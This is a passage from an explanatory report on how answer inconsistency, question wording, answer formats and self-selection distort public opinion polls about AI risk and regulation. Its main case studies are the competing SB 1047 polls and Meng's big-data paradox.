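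Correcting published majorities upwards with this formula would be a mistake. At an error rate of 14.6%, even a unanimous public would produce a result of only 85%, but the AI Policy Institute's off-switch question got 93% agreement among those who took a side. Either people answer easy, one-sided questions much more consistently than they choose between candidates, or most errors are towards "yes", as would happen if some respondents agree with everything. In the second case, the published majority is too large. The formula also assumes that everyone has a view. If half of the respondents answered at random, with equal chances of either answer, and the other half never changed their answers, 25% of answers would still change, but an 80:20 split among the people with real views would show up as 65:35.

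Inconsistent answers distort rankings of harms more than headline majorities. If people truly consider fraud worse than job losses by 54 to 46, the 8-point lead shrinks to under 6 points, which a poll of 1,000 can't reliably distinguish from a tie. People may also answer less consistently about some harms than others. Suppose 80% of people truly worry about loss of control and 70% about job losses, but respondents misreport their view 25% of the time on loss of control, which they find harder to answer, and 5% of the time on job losses. The poll will show 65% worried about loss of control and 68% about job losses, which reverses the true order. These numbers are invented, but Converse's finding about remote subjects suggests that error rates may well differ in this direction. A ranking with gaps of a few points shouldn't decide where money goes, even if the sample is large.

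### Who says "not sure"

Few polls put the same question to the same people twice, so the share who answer "don't know" is often the best available clue to how many lack a real opinion. That share depends on whether the poll explicitly offers "don't know" as an option. Smith cites an experiment in the 1978 General Social Survey, a long-running US study, in which people placed themselves on a scale from liberal to conservative. When "don't know" was not offered, 4.7% gave that answer, compared with 22.4% when it was. Some of the additional people probably had weak views and chose "don't know" because it was easier.

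Pew Research Center offered "not sure" as an answer to many of its AI questions this year. The figures below come from its February survey of 5,119 adults, *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), and its June survey of 3,488, reported in *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) and in Pew's release on jobs.

| Question | Month in 2026 | Not sure |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the US or China is more advanced in AI | June | 33% |
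| Whether AI will widen the gap between rich and poor countries | June | 25% |
| AI's impact on you personally over 20 years | February | 19% |
| Whether AI is advancing too quickly | February | 16% |
| Whether AI will make your personal information less secure | February | 16% |
| Whether AI will lead to more or fewer US jobs over 20 years | June | 14% |
| AI's impact on society over 20 years | February | 13% |
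| Confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively | February | 7% |
| Confidence in US companies to use AI responsibly | February | 6% |

Questions that asked for international comparisons drew the most "not sure" answers, much as Converse would have expected. But more people were unsure about AI's effect on themselves than on society, perhaps because they often hear forecasts about society and none about their own lives.

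People who are unsure about the pace of AI seem to come mostly from the less worried side. In Pew's poll, 63% said "too quickly", 19% "about the right pace" and 2% "too slowly", while 16% were not sure. In AP-NORC's September poll, nearly everyone picked a pace, and the two less worried answers together drew 14 points more than in Pew's. The polls were seven months apart and worded differently, but the worried majority was about the same size in both, which is a good sign that it doesn't consist of people who were pushed into answering.

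A third of Americans told Pew they weren't sure whether the US or China was ahead in AI, yet nearly everyone rated how important it was for the US to lead, and 43% called it extremely or very important. Smith describes a similar gap in a 1970s Gallup survey, in which 96% had an opinion on how important a balanced federal budget was, but 25% didn't know whether the budget was balanced. Among those who considered a balanced budget very important, 65% knew that the budget wasn't balanced, compared with 85% of those who considered it unimportant. A high importance rating can reflect a sincere value, but it isn't evidence that people know the facts.

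### What "AI" brings to mind

Even people who answer firmly may be thinking of a different kind of AI than the pollster had in mind. In February, Pew Research Center asked people for the first type of AI they thought of. The most common answer was chatbots (29%), followed by robots and science fiction (8%) and images and videos (7%). Only 1% mentioned scams, fraud or impersonation, and fewer than 0.5% mentioned AI agents, which are central to many expert worries about loss of control.

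Second Raven's *What Do People Really Think About AI* describes a survey of how opinions of AI vary with the effects people have in mind. On 30 October 2025, Second Raven asked 500 US adults whether products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, and then had an AI interviewer ask what they had been thinking of. Overall, 50% agreed and 20% disagreed. Among those who had thought only of AI's effects on individuals, such as saving time or finding information, 62% agreed and 10% disagreed. Among the 36% who had considered any effects on society, such as on jobs or privacy, 31% agreed and 39% disagreed.

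The second group contained only about 180 people, so its 8-point lead for drawbacks could easily be chance, but the gap between 62% and 31% is too wide to explain that way. Second Raven claims that people's frame of reference entirely determined their answers. However, the interviews came after the question, and someone who already disliked AI may have cited jobs and privacy to justify the answer. Second Raven also has an interest in the result, since the article promotes its own AI-run interviews as the remedy for misleading polls. It set out to explain why an Ipsos poll found Americans split 42% to 41% on this question, but its own result of 50% to 20% didn't reproduce that split.

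Still, the basic finding is plausible and fits Zaller's account. The same person may answer as a satisfied chatbot user one day and as a worried parent the next. If so, a question that names the harm and the system involved should produce more stable answers than one about "AI", although its wording can bias them.

Researchers rarely check whether respondents understand a question or would answer it the same way twice. According to Hinck, King and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Evidence that Respondents Understand Your Survey Questions?*, the best way to check understanding is a detailed conversation with respondents about what they took a question to mean, but few researchers do this because it takes so long. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* criticizes surveys that gather people's preferences for use in AI systems, because most ask each question only once. Repeating a question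 costs much less than interviewing people. Jenke and King recommend asking the most important question a second time in the same survey, so a ministry that commissions a poll on AI harms could learn how often respondents change their answers by adding one question.

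## How the wording of a question changes the answer

In early August 2024, the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) found that Californian voters supported an AI safety bill by 65% to 25%. Four days later, a pollster working for the California Chamber of Commerce began asking about the same bill and found 28% in favour and 46% against. Both polls were online, with about 1,000 respondents each. Views of AI don't change that much in a week, and random variation is far too small to explain the reversal. The main difference was the text respondents read before giving an opinion.

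Strictly, a framing effect is a change in answers caused by how a question is worded when its subject stays the same. Comparing polls by different organisations rarely isolates this effect, because the polls also differ in sample, date and answer options. Experiments can isolate it by randomly assigning people different wordings.

### The fight over SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, would have made developers of the largest AI models write safety plans to prevent mass casualties and mass damage. As Garrison Lovely reported in The American Prospect, it applied only to developers who spent more than $100 million training a model, more than the estimated training cost of any model then known. The state's attorney general could have sued if a model caused harm or imminently threatened public safety and its developer had either ignored its own plan or fallen short of industry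 best practice.

Both sides commissioned polls. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, one of the bill's co-sponsors, found 77% support in May. AIPI, which campaigns for regulation, found 59% in July, 65% in early August and 70% later that month. Politico's California newsletter reported the Chamber's poll just before the final votes, when the Chamber had not yet published the questions. Lovely obtained them, and Wiener said they described "a made-up bill no one is authoring". The Chamber replied that its wording came from the bill.

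The legislature passed the bill by 49 to 15 in the Assembly and 29 to 9 in the Senate, according to Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, an account sympathetic to the bill. While Governor Gavin Newsom was deciding whether to sign it, another co-sponsor, Economic Security Project Action, announced that 80% of US voters wanted him to. AIPI published a poll whose questions it had written with Dean Ball, a Mercatus Center researcher who was sceptical of AI regulation.

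Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. None of the polls had included a question about this objection. He then convened a group of experts to propose rules. In 2025 he signed Senator Scott Wiener's next bill, SB 53, which Wiener's office said wrote the companies' voluntary safety commitments into law.

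### What respondents read

AIPI's July question, printed in full in Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024), described the bill as requiring safety tests and making developers liable for catastrophic harm if they had not taken appropriate precautions. It then gave supporters' warnings of cyberattacks and biological weapons, and opponents' warnings of lost innovation, "needless" red tape and companies leaving California, with small and open-source developers hit hardest.

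*California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) reproduces the Chamber's text, which contained no argument for the bill and did not mention safety. Respondents were told that a new agency would "determine how AI models can be developed" and that "small startup companies" might pay tens of millions of dollars in fines if they didn't implement "orders from state bureaucrats". They were also told that such rules might drive investment and jobs out of the state.

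YouGov's question for the co-sponsor, by contrast, was worded in the bill's favor. According to Economic Security Project Action's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024), respondents read that companies would have to test for risks such as a shutdown of the power grid or the creation of biological weapons, and then add "reasonable safeguards", but they read no argument against the bill.

The question AIPI wrote with Ball listed more of the bill's provisions, including audits, a new state board and civil lawsuits by the attorney general. According to AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, the question also included a better argument against the bill than AIPI had used in July, namely that the bill could concentrate power in the AI industry by harming open-source AI.

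The last column below leaves out people who were neutral or unsure.

| Poll in 2024 | Sample | Case presented | For | Against | Neither | For, among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI, 9 July | 1,000 Californians | Both sides | 59% | 20% | 22% | 75% |
| AIPI, 4–5 August | 1,000 Californian voters | Both sides | 65% | 25% | 10% | 72% |
| Rosenblatt for the Chamber, 9–12 August | 1,005 likely Californian voters | Opponents only | 28% | 46% | 26% | 38% |
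| YouGov for Economic Security Project Action, 11–13 September: support or oppose | 1,136 US registered voters | Supporters only | 78% | 12% | 10% | 87% |
| The same poll: sign or reject | The same | Supporters only | 80% | 20% | Not offered | 80% |
| AIPI and Ball, 13–14 September | 1,018 likely Californian voters | Both sides | 62% | 25% | 13% | 71% |
| The same poll, with backers and critics named | The same | Both sides | 48% | 33% | 19% | 59% |

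### What made the difference

Three features found only in the Chamber's poll could still explain why it showed less support for the bill than AIPI's: it left out the case for the bill, mentioned fines on small startups, and asked another question just before this one. Neutral answers explain little of the gap, because leaving out the Chamber's 26% still gives 38% in favour, against AIPI's 72%. The samples and dates don't explain it either. The warnings about bureaucracy and departing companies don't explain it by themselves, since AIPI's respondents had read similar ones in July and still backed the bill by three to one.

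The Chamber's description of the fines did not match the bill, since hardly any small startup spends $100 million on training a model. The "agency" was real, but in AIPI's July poll 53% supported creating a Frontier Model Division to oversee compliance and only 13% opposed it. So the idea of a regulator became unpopular only when the Chamber tied it to bureaucrats and fines. Just before asking about the bill, the Chamber also told respondents that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million new jobs, and asked how important it was for the state to lead the industry. About 80% said it was very or somewhat important. Nobody tested the poll without that question, so we don't know how much of the effect it caused.

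The rise in AIPI's own figures from 59% to 65% is also less than it seems. Opposition rose too, from 20% to 25%, and the proportion in favour among people who took a side fell slightly. The main change was that fewer people said they weren't sure.

Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) took its headline figure from a question that asked whether Newsom should sign or reject the bill, with no "not sure" option. Earlier in the survey, 10% of the same respondents had been unsure about the bill. When they had to choose, the share in favour rose by 2 points and the share against by 8, so most of the undecided leaned towards "reject", which the headline figure doesn't show. A July AIPI poll offered the same choice with a "not sure" option, and 52% of Californians wanted Newsom to sign, 14% wanted a veto and 34% weren't sure. Among those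 who chose, 79% wanted him to sign, almost exactly YouGov's figure. The answer options alone could therefore account for the difference between 52% and 80%, although the samples also differed.

The three polls that presented both sides' arguments gave similar results, at 71% to 75% of those who took a side. Ball's involvement barely changed the result, which suggests that AIPI's earlier question was reasonably fair despite its sponsor's aims. AIPI worded its other August questions less carefully. AIPI's *Californians Support Strong Version of SB1047, Disagree With Anthropic’s Proposed Changes* reports that 69% preferred enforcing safety standards "before any potential harm occurs" to holding companies liable only after a catastrophe. Few people would choose to wait for a catastrophe, and respondents could easily miss that the real dispute was about how much a state agency should do in advance.

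All of these numbers describe reactions to a paragraph. Most respondents had probably never thought about the bill before, and its text was still changing. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) argues that misrepresentations of the text influenced the bill's final amendment. A poll that gives both sides' arguments is a fair estimate of how voters would react to hearing both, but it isn't evidence that Californians were already demanding the bill.

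### Adding names

The joint poll then asked respondents which side's arguments they agreed with more, and support dropped to 54%, with 28% siding with the critics. Next, it named some of the supporters, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk, the *Los Angeles Times* and a large union. It also named critics, including former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, San Francisco mayor London Breed, and many startups and investors. After hearing who was on each side, 48% sided with the supporters and 33% with the critics.

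Democrats went from 61–24 in favour on the question about arguments to 50–32 on the question with names, while Republicans hardly moved, from 46–35 to 47–38. This pattern would fit many Democrats knowing little about the bill but trusting Pelosi. It doesn't prove that explanation, because respondents also read the arguments again in a different form and the order of the questions never varied. But people in a real campaign learn which politicians are on which side, so the 48–33 result may be a better forecast of a public fight over the bill than 62–25. The 62–25 result is more useful to a regulator who wants to know what people think of the bill's contents.

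### Experiments on wording and reading matter

Experiments that randomly assign people to read different texts can show which differences in wording matter. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested the common complaint that words such as "think" and "decide" exaggerate what AI systems are and so distort public opinion. Between January and May 2026, the researchers recruited 900 Americans online and kept the 815 who passed a reading test. Most read seven or eight pages about either chatbot-style language models or recommendation systems, in a version with or without human-like language. For example, one version stated that nobody understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other stated that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them".

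Participants answered questions before and after reading about loss of human control, the replacement of workers, safety testing, AI's effect on society and who is responsible for harms. The researchers compared the changes in their answers using Bayes factors, which express how many times better the data fit one hypothesis than another. For 12 of the 13 outcomes, the pooled data favoured little or no difference between the two versions, and the other outcome was inconclusive.

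Another 97 participants read unedited articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards, they had a worse view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. The Bayes factor for the first change was over 147,000, which is very strong evidence that their views shifted. But there was no comparison group, and people who have just read several alarming articles may guess what the researchers expect. The evidence on whether the articles changed views about loss of control was inconclusive. So a single reading session can change some answers, and the substance of the text seems to matter more than its vocabulary. The experiment doesn't rule out an effect from years of reading about AI that "thinks".

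Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the worry that talk of extinction makes people care less about harms such as bias and misinformation. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants in total, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. Each group read five news headlines with short introductions, about either existential risks, immediate risks or benefits, except for a control group that read none.

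Headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently lower concern about present harms. Ratings of how serious those harms would be fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale in the second experiment, just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests, and rose by a negligible 0.11 in the larger third experiment. Participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones regardless of what they read. Asking about extinction first is therefore unlikely to make respondents dismiss present harms later in a survey, although headlines are only a rough substitute for survey questions.

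The choice of scale also affected the result. In the third experiment, the researchers measured the same effect on two scales. On the five-point scale, the effect was 0.25 points, about 6% of the scale's range, and clearly significant. On the ten-point scale, it was 0.31 points, about 3% of the range, and not significant after correction. Hoes and Gilardi also came to suspect that their "capability" question mixed up how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. In the later experiments they asked about likelihood and impact separately, as a risk assessment also needs to do.

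Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, varied the content of the proposed regulation instead of the wording of the question. In December 2025 they ran a conjoint experiment, asking 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States to choose between pairs of proposals whose features varied at random. Each proposal put safety or innovation first, relied on governments or companies, and worked at the national or international level.

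People chose proposals that put safety first about 56% of the time and proposals that put innovation first about 44% of the time, a gap of 12 percentage points. The gaps on the other two features were about a quarter as large. The preference for safety was weakest in India and China, and in China it could have been due to chance. When people rated the proposals one at a time on a seven-point scale, even the less popular features scored above the midpoint. Judging by the ratings alone, people would welcome nearly every kind of regulation, and it was clear which kind they preferred only when they chose between proposals.

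### Very small probabilities

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, found the largest known effect of question format on the public's estimates of AI risk. It asked 912 US college graduates for the probability that various catastrophes would happen by 2100. Their median answer was 5% for human extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

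In a follow-up survey, the institute asked people from the same sample to fill in the X in a "1-in-X" chance. It first gave them ten examples, including a coin flip at 1 in 2, death by lightning at 1 in 300,000 and a newborn growing up to be US president at 1 in 10 million. The median estimate fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and to 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. *A major flaw* (2025), a critique of one of the institute's later surveys, puts the gap between the two surveys' answers on extinction from any cause at 750,000-fold. The gap for AI extinction is 600,000-fold.

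The format and the examples changed at the same time. Someone who wants to express 1 in 30 million as a percentage has to write 0.0000033%, and hardly anyone will, so people who mean "very unlikely" write a small percentage such as 1% or 2%. The examples act as anchors, meaning numbers that pull estimates towards them. Most of the graduates probably had no probability of AI extinction in mind, so after reading about lightning and presidents they gave an answer of the same order. A better test would separate the two effects by giving people percentages with the lightning example, or the 1-in-X format with everyday examples such as the roll of a die.

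The opposite effect occurs when people read a probability instead of producing one. According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), they generally see "5%" as less risky than "1 in 20", although the two are equal. Some people may therefore feel that 1% and 1 in a million are equally unlikely.

One of the institute's researchers, replying to the critique, objected that the problem is mainly one of measuring low probabilities, not of how a question is phrased. The distinction is sensible, but it doesn't make the public's median usable. With about 8 billion people in the world, a 2% chance of extinction amounts to 160 million expected deaths, and a chance of 1 in 30 million amounts to fewer than 300. A government that used the public's median to calculate a measure's benefit would treat AI extinction as either its top priority or a negligible one, depending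 on the format of the answer box. Another staff member, in the discussion under *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, expected the effect to be smaller among experts and practised forecasters, but that would need a separate test.

Asking people to choose from ranges instead of typing a number creates other difficulties. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median audience member at a Harvard University event put the probability that AI would cause extinction or severe disempowerment in the 40–60% range. AI researchers who typed their own number in answer to a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. The ranges may have contributed to the difference, but so may the wording, the two years between the surveys and the audience's choice to attend an event on the subject.

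### When wording makes little difference

Some wording changes that look important barely affect the answers. In a 2019 report for GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked 2,000 Americans whether they agreed that a technology needs careful management. They randomly varied whether the statement referred to "AI", "robots" or "AI and robots", and the answers didn't differ significantly. Overall, 82% agreed and 6% disagreed. Respondents didn't treat the words as synonyms, because in another experiment in the same survey "AI" and "robotics" brought different products to mind. The statement was probably too easy to accept for the choice of term to matter, since few people would want any powerful technology managed carelessly.

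A second experiment in the survey found that answers about job losses did not differ significantly whether the question specified 10 years, 20 years, 50 years or no period. This is less reassuring, because people who had considered the time frame should have answered differently for 10 and 50 years. The result suggests that many were expressing a general feeling about jobs. When Rethink Priorities (2023) asked Americans about both 10 and 50 years, 9% thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within 10 years and 22% within 50. The different topic may explain why the time frame mattered there, but seeing both periods may also have prompted people to pay attention to them.

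Support for pausing AI research held up well under different wordings in spring 2023, after an open letter called for a pause. YouGov tried three versions, one of which included a short statement of opposition, and found 58–61% in favour and 19–23% against. Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 Americans a more cautiously worded question. It referred to "some" technology leaders who had signed the letter, where one YouGov version had said more than 1,000, and it included the view of other technology leaders who disagreed. Supporters still outnumbered opponents by about two to one, with 51% in favour, 25% against and 20% neutral.

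Unlike the SB 1047 polls, every version of the pause polls described the same simple proposal. None told respondents that a pause would lead to fines for small startups or prevent a biological attack.

Similar wording doesn't guarantee similar results, though. In a January 2023 Monmouth University poll, 55% favoured and 41% opposed a federal agency to regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Three months later, Rethink Priorities asked a very similar question and found 70% in favour and 21% against. Differences of 15 points can evidently come from the sample, the mode of interview, the date or the surrounding questions, so comparing two polls can't show that a single word caused a gap of that size.

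### How pollsters can tilt a question

Some people agree by default, as Pew's test of opt-in panels showed. The effect is strongest when a proposal has an obvious benefit and no visible drawback. In October 2026 the Republican polling firm Inquire tested ten AI safety measures on 501 likely voters in Iowa and 504 in Ohio. *AI safety measures win over 70% of voters in Iowa and Ohio* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that every measure won at least 73% support, and that keeping the most dangerous AI from enemies won 94% in Iowa. Like the off-switch question, the list involved no trade-off, so the results mainly show which measures candidates can safely endorse.

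A think tank that favours lighter regulation can use the same technique. The Cicero Institute's *Voters Weigh in on AI and America's Future* includes a February 2025 questionnaire for 1,170 likely voters. One question asked whether it should be "easier or more difficult" for companies to develop AI that helps researchers find cures for rare diseases. Others asked the same about AI for national security, grocery prices and predicting natural disasters. Someone who wants strict testing of medical AI would have to answer that developing AI to help find cures should be more difficult.

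In AIPI's July poll, opposition to the eight parts of SB 1047 tested individually ranged from 5% to 13%, but opposition to the whole bill was 20%. The question on the whole bill included several reasons to oppose it, while the questions on the parts included none.

The choice of verb in a poll can favor one side of a debate. In May 2026 a pro-regulation group polled the districts of two members of Congress whose bill would stop states from regulating the development of AI models. Tech Oversight Project's *Obernolte and Trahan’s Constituents Oppose Their Efforts to Weaken AI Laws* (2026) reports that 56% of 866 likely voters in one district and 63% of 637 in the other opposed efforts to "weaken" laws on catastrophic risk. The group's release didn't describe the proposal as its supporters would, as a way to replace many state rules with one national rule.

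The Chamber's 2024 poll found that 51% of Californians wanted AI safety policy at the federal level and 25% at the state level. By contrast, *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* (Toscano and Bailey, 2025) reported heavy opposition to a law that would "block states from regulating AI for ten years". In November 2025, when Congress proposed to block state laws through a defence bill, the same think tank, the Institute for Family Studies, found 57% against and 19% in favour (*New Poll Shows Americans Overwhelmingly Oppose Federal Preemption of State AI Regulations*, 2025).

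These majorities don't necessarily conflict, because someone can prefer a federal law and still object to removing state laws before a federal one exists. In the joint poll by AIPI and Ball, which made that condition explicit, 47% wanted California to take the lead if Congress remained inactive, while 34% thought only the federal government should regulate. The questions behind these majorities were about different things, so this is not strictly a framing effect, but the headlines made the results look like answers to one question.

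Earlier questions can also affect answers to later ones. A November 2025 poll for the technology industry association TechNet (2025) asked people how confident they felt using AI tools, how optimistic they were about AI's effect on their own lives, and who was leading the race to develop it. Respondents who have just thought about their own convenience and international rivalry may well be less inclined to support restrictions, while those who have just been asked about deepfakes and bioweapons may well be more inclined. Lundgren and Tallberg reduced this problem by randomizing the order of their topics, which adds almost nothing to the cost of an online poll.

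### Signs of a loaded question

To judge a survey result, a reader first needs the questionnaire, including the questions that came before the one in the headline. A percentage in a press release deserves almost no weight until the sponsor publishes it. Readers can then check the questionnaire's factual claims, as Lovely did with the startups, and see whether the headline matches the question, since support for AI safety is not the same as support for a particular bill.

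A question is probably loaded if a well-informed opponent would have to change a verb or add a cost before recognising its description of the proposal. Another bad sign is that nobody could comfortably give the unwelcome answer. Inquire offered voters a choice between "reasonable" safety measures and innovation with fewer rules, and 67% chose the safety measures in both states. A supporter of fewer rules might have called those measures "costly" instead.

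The answer options need the same scrutiny. A figure from a question with a "not sure" option can be compared with one from a forced-choice question only after excluding the "not sure" answers. When a question asks for a probability, readers should check the smallest number respondents could easily enter and any examples they saw before the question.

An interested sponsor is a reason to check a poll's wording, and so is an undisclosed one. Inquire's memo, for example, didn't disclose who paid for its poll. But AIPI's results agreed with those of the poll it wrote with Ball, which suggests that an interested sponsor can ask a fair question. Involving people who disagree with one another before fieldwork begins is a good sign. Fox News has a Democratic and a Republican firm run its polls together, and Fox News (2026) warns readers that wording and order can influence the results. Carnegie California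 (2025) invited comments from industry, civil society and government before it surveyed 1,601 Californians, but made the final decision on the questions itself.

A loaded poll can still be informative when its result goes against its slant. The Chamber gave its respondents only reasons to reject SB 1047, some of them wrong, yet fewer than half opposed it. This result is stronger evidence that the bill was not deeply unpopular than the co-sponsor's 80% figure is evidence that it was popular.

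## Who answers, and who is missing

Even a fairly worded question gives a misleading result if the people who answer it differ from the people who don't. One example is a public event at Harvard University on 11 March 2026, attended by about 180 people. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, summarised his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, questioned him and raised counterarguments. They polled the audience before and after the discussion.

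In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares report that 129 people answered the survey before the event, 113 after it and 89 both times. On average, those 89 put the probability that AI will cause extinction or severe disempowerment, if companies proceed largely unimpeded, at 50.5% before the event and 56.9% after it. Before the event, 93% of them already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In a 2023 national poll, 70% agreed with the same statement, as did about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024.

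The 89 people chose to come, to answer and to answer again at the end, and Kestin and Soares acknowledge the likely self-selection. Only one of the 89 had heard nothing about such arguments before. Kestin and Soares calculate that the answers are about 3,700 times as likely if people tended to move upwards as if moves up and down were equally common. That makes luck a very poor explanation for the rise, but only among these 89 people. Of the 15 who had heard a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised it and two lowered it. An audience with a different mixture of people could easily have moved by a different amount, or hardly at all.

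A bigger hall would not have helped, because it would have held more people of the same kind.

### Meng's identity

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng worked out how much damage self-selection does. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, showed that the error of a sample mean is always the product of three things:

error = correlation between responding and the answer × √((1 − f)/f) × spread of the answers

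In symbols, with Ḡn for the sample mean and ḠN for the mean of the whole population, this is

Ḡn − ḠN = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here f is the share of the population that responded. The correlation ρ is zero if people with different answers are equally likely to respond. The spread σ is the standard deviation of the answers. For a yes-or-no question, it is √(p(1 − p)), or 0.5 when the public is evenly split.

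In the proof, each member of the population has a number R, which is 1 if they responded and 0 if they didn't, and a number G for their answer. The sample mean is the average of R × G divided by the average of R, and the average of R is f. Subtracting the population mean leaves the covariance of R and G, divided by f. That covariance is the correlation between R and G multiplied by their standard deviations, and the standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)). Dividing that by f gives √((1 − f)/f). Because the proof uses only algebra, the result holds for any sample, however people came to be in it, as long as the recorded answers are true.

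Suppose that 10,000 of the 260 million or so adults in the United States respond to a consultation with a yes-or-no question on which the public is evenly split. Then f is about 0.0000385 and the square root is about 161. If the correlation is only 0.001, the error is 0.001 × 161 × 0.5, or about 8 percentage points. The consultation would show 58% in favour instead of 50%, while the usual formula would give it a margin of error of 1 point. Meng also derived the size of the random sample that would typically be this far off:

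effective sample size = f / ((1 − f) × ρ²)

In the example this comes to 38. On this question, the 10,000 responses contain about as much information as 38 people drawn at random.

A correlation of 0.001 between people's views and whether they respond is small only because almost nobody responds. If the public is evenly split, one side will make up 58% of responses if its members are nearly 40% more likely to respond than those on the other side. In a real consultation the difference could be far greater. If supporters were ten times as likely to respond as opponents, the result would be 91% to 9%, yet the correlation would still be only 0.005, and the effective sample size would be between one and two people.

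Collecting more responses in the same way doesn't reduce the bias either. If the campaign reached ten times as many people and supporters remained 40% more likely to respond, 100,000 responses would still split 58 to 42. The correlation would rise to about 0.003, cancelling the gain from the larger sampling fraction f. Only the reported margin of error would shrink, from 1 point to 0.3. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox, in which more data makes people more confident in a wrong estimate.

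After an election, researchers can calculate the correlation between whether people responded to a survey and how they voted. Meng estimated it at about −0.005 for people who said they would vote for Donald Trump in a large academic survey in 2016. At that level, 2.3 million responses would be equivalent to a random sample of about 400. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (Chooi, 2026) repeated the calculation for 2024 with a survey of 60,000 adults and found an effective sample size between 12 and 22 in every state. The 4,222 respondents in Texas were equivalent to a random sample of 19. Chooi used the unweighted figures because the survey's final weights include the election result itself, so these numbers overstate the error of a normal published poll.

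### Very large surveys that were wrong

Weighted surveys can also be badly wrong. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys' estimates of how many US adults had received a first COVID-19 vaccine dose with the official count by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

| Survey | Respondents | How it found them | Overestimate by mid-May 2021 |
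|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook survey | About 250,000 a week | Invitations to active Facebook users | 17 points |
| Census Bureau's Household Pulse | About 75,000 a wave | Emails and text messages to randomly chosen households | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | About 1,000 a wave | A panel recruited by post from random addresses | 4.2 points |

In April 2021, the Facebook survey's effective sample size was below 10. The smallest survey was the most accurate, and its 95% confidence interval contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) reports a similar result in India, where a survey with a median of 25,000 respondents was less accurate on vaccination than one with 2,700. A small sample does not guarantee accuracy, though, since two of the three other small or medium-sized surveys that Bradley and colleagues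 checked missed the official figure.

The Census Bureau's survey failed even though it started from a random sample. The Bureau could reach only the four-fifths of addresses for which it had a phone number or an email address, and most of the people it contacted didn't reply. A ministry therefore can't assume that a survey is sound just because an official statistics agency ran it or because it started from a random sample.

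A survey that gets the percentages wrong can also get the order wrong, so a ministry may not be able to rely on it even to rank harms. In March 2021, the two big surveys' rankings of the states by vaccination rate barely agreed with the official ranking, with rank correlations of 0.31 and 0.26, where 1 means the same order. By May, when the differences in vaccination between states had presumably grown, the correlations had risen to 0.78 and 0.74.

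*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to the vaccine study, objects that the correlation reflects only sampling bias, when surveys have other sources of error, and that it doesn't show whether a survey is suitable for tracking trends. The calculated correlation can grow even if people's willingness to respond stays the same, but in this case both big surveys also got the trend wrong, exaggerating how fast vaccination was rising. The stronger reason for caution is that the calculation needs a true figure to compare with. Nobody has one for concern about AI, so nobody can calculate the correlation for an AI poll or show that it is small.

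### Probability panels, opt-in panels and refusals

A probability panel recruits at random, so it also invites people who would never look for a survey. Ipsos lends tablets and pays for internet access for panel members without it at home. When Bradley and colleagues removed the 21 such members from one Axios–Ipsos wave of about 1,000 people, the vaccination estimate moved half a percentage point further from the truth. People without home internet probably use AI less than anyone else, and an online opt-in poll on AI never reaches them.

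This helps explain why opt-in samples had twice the average error in Pew Research Center's benchmark test. According to a Pew presentation, the difference remained even though Pew had weighted all six samples on the same 12 variables, including religion, internet use, volunteering and party.

Probability panels can also be unrepresentative, because most people who are invited don't respond, and those who do may differ from those who don't. Verasight, a company that sells online samples, cites an analysis of 355 polls from the two months before the 2020 US presidential election. The 81 polls with probability-based samples all overestimated Joe Biden's share, and their average error of 6 points was larger than that of the other polls. Verasight has a commercial interest in the comparison, but the result is still a reason for caution. Surveys of AI researchers have the same problem, since most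 of the researchers they invite don't reply.

Opt-in pollsters also report response rates, but they calculate them only among people who had already signed up to take surveys, so these rates can't be compared with the rate for a random sample of addresses. For example, the Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground in Colorado's Battleground District?* (2026) describes a series of surveys on 14 policy topics, including AI, that drew on several opt-in panels and had response rates of about 7% to 9%.

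### What weighting can and cannot repair

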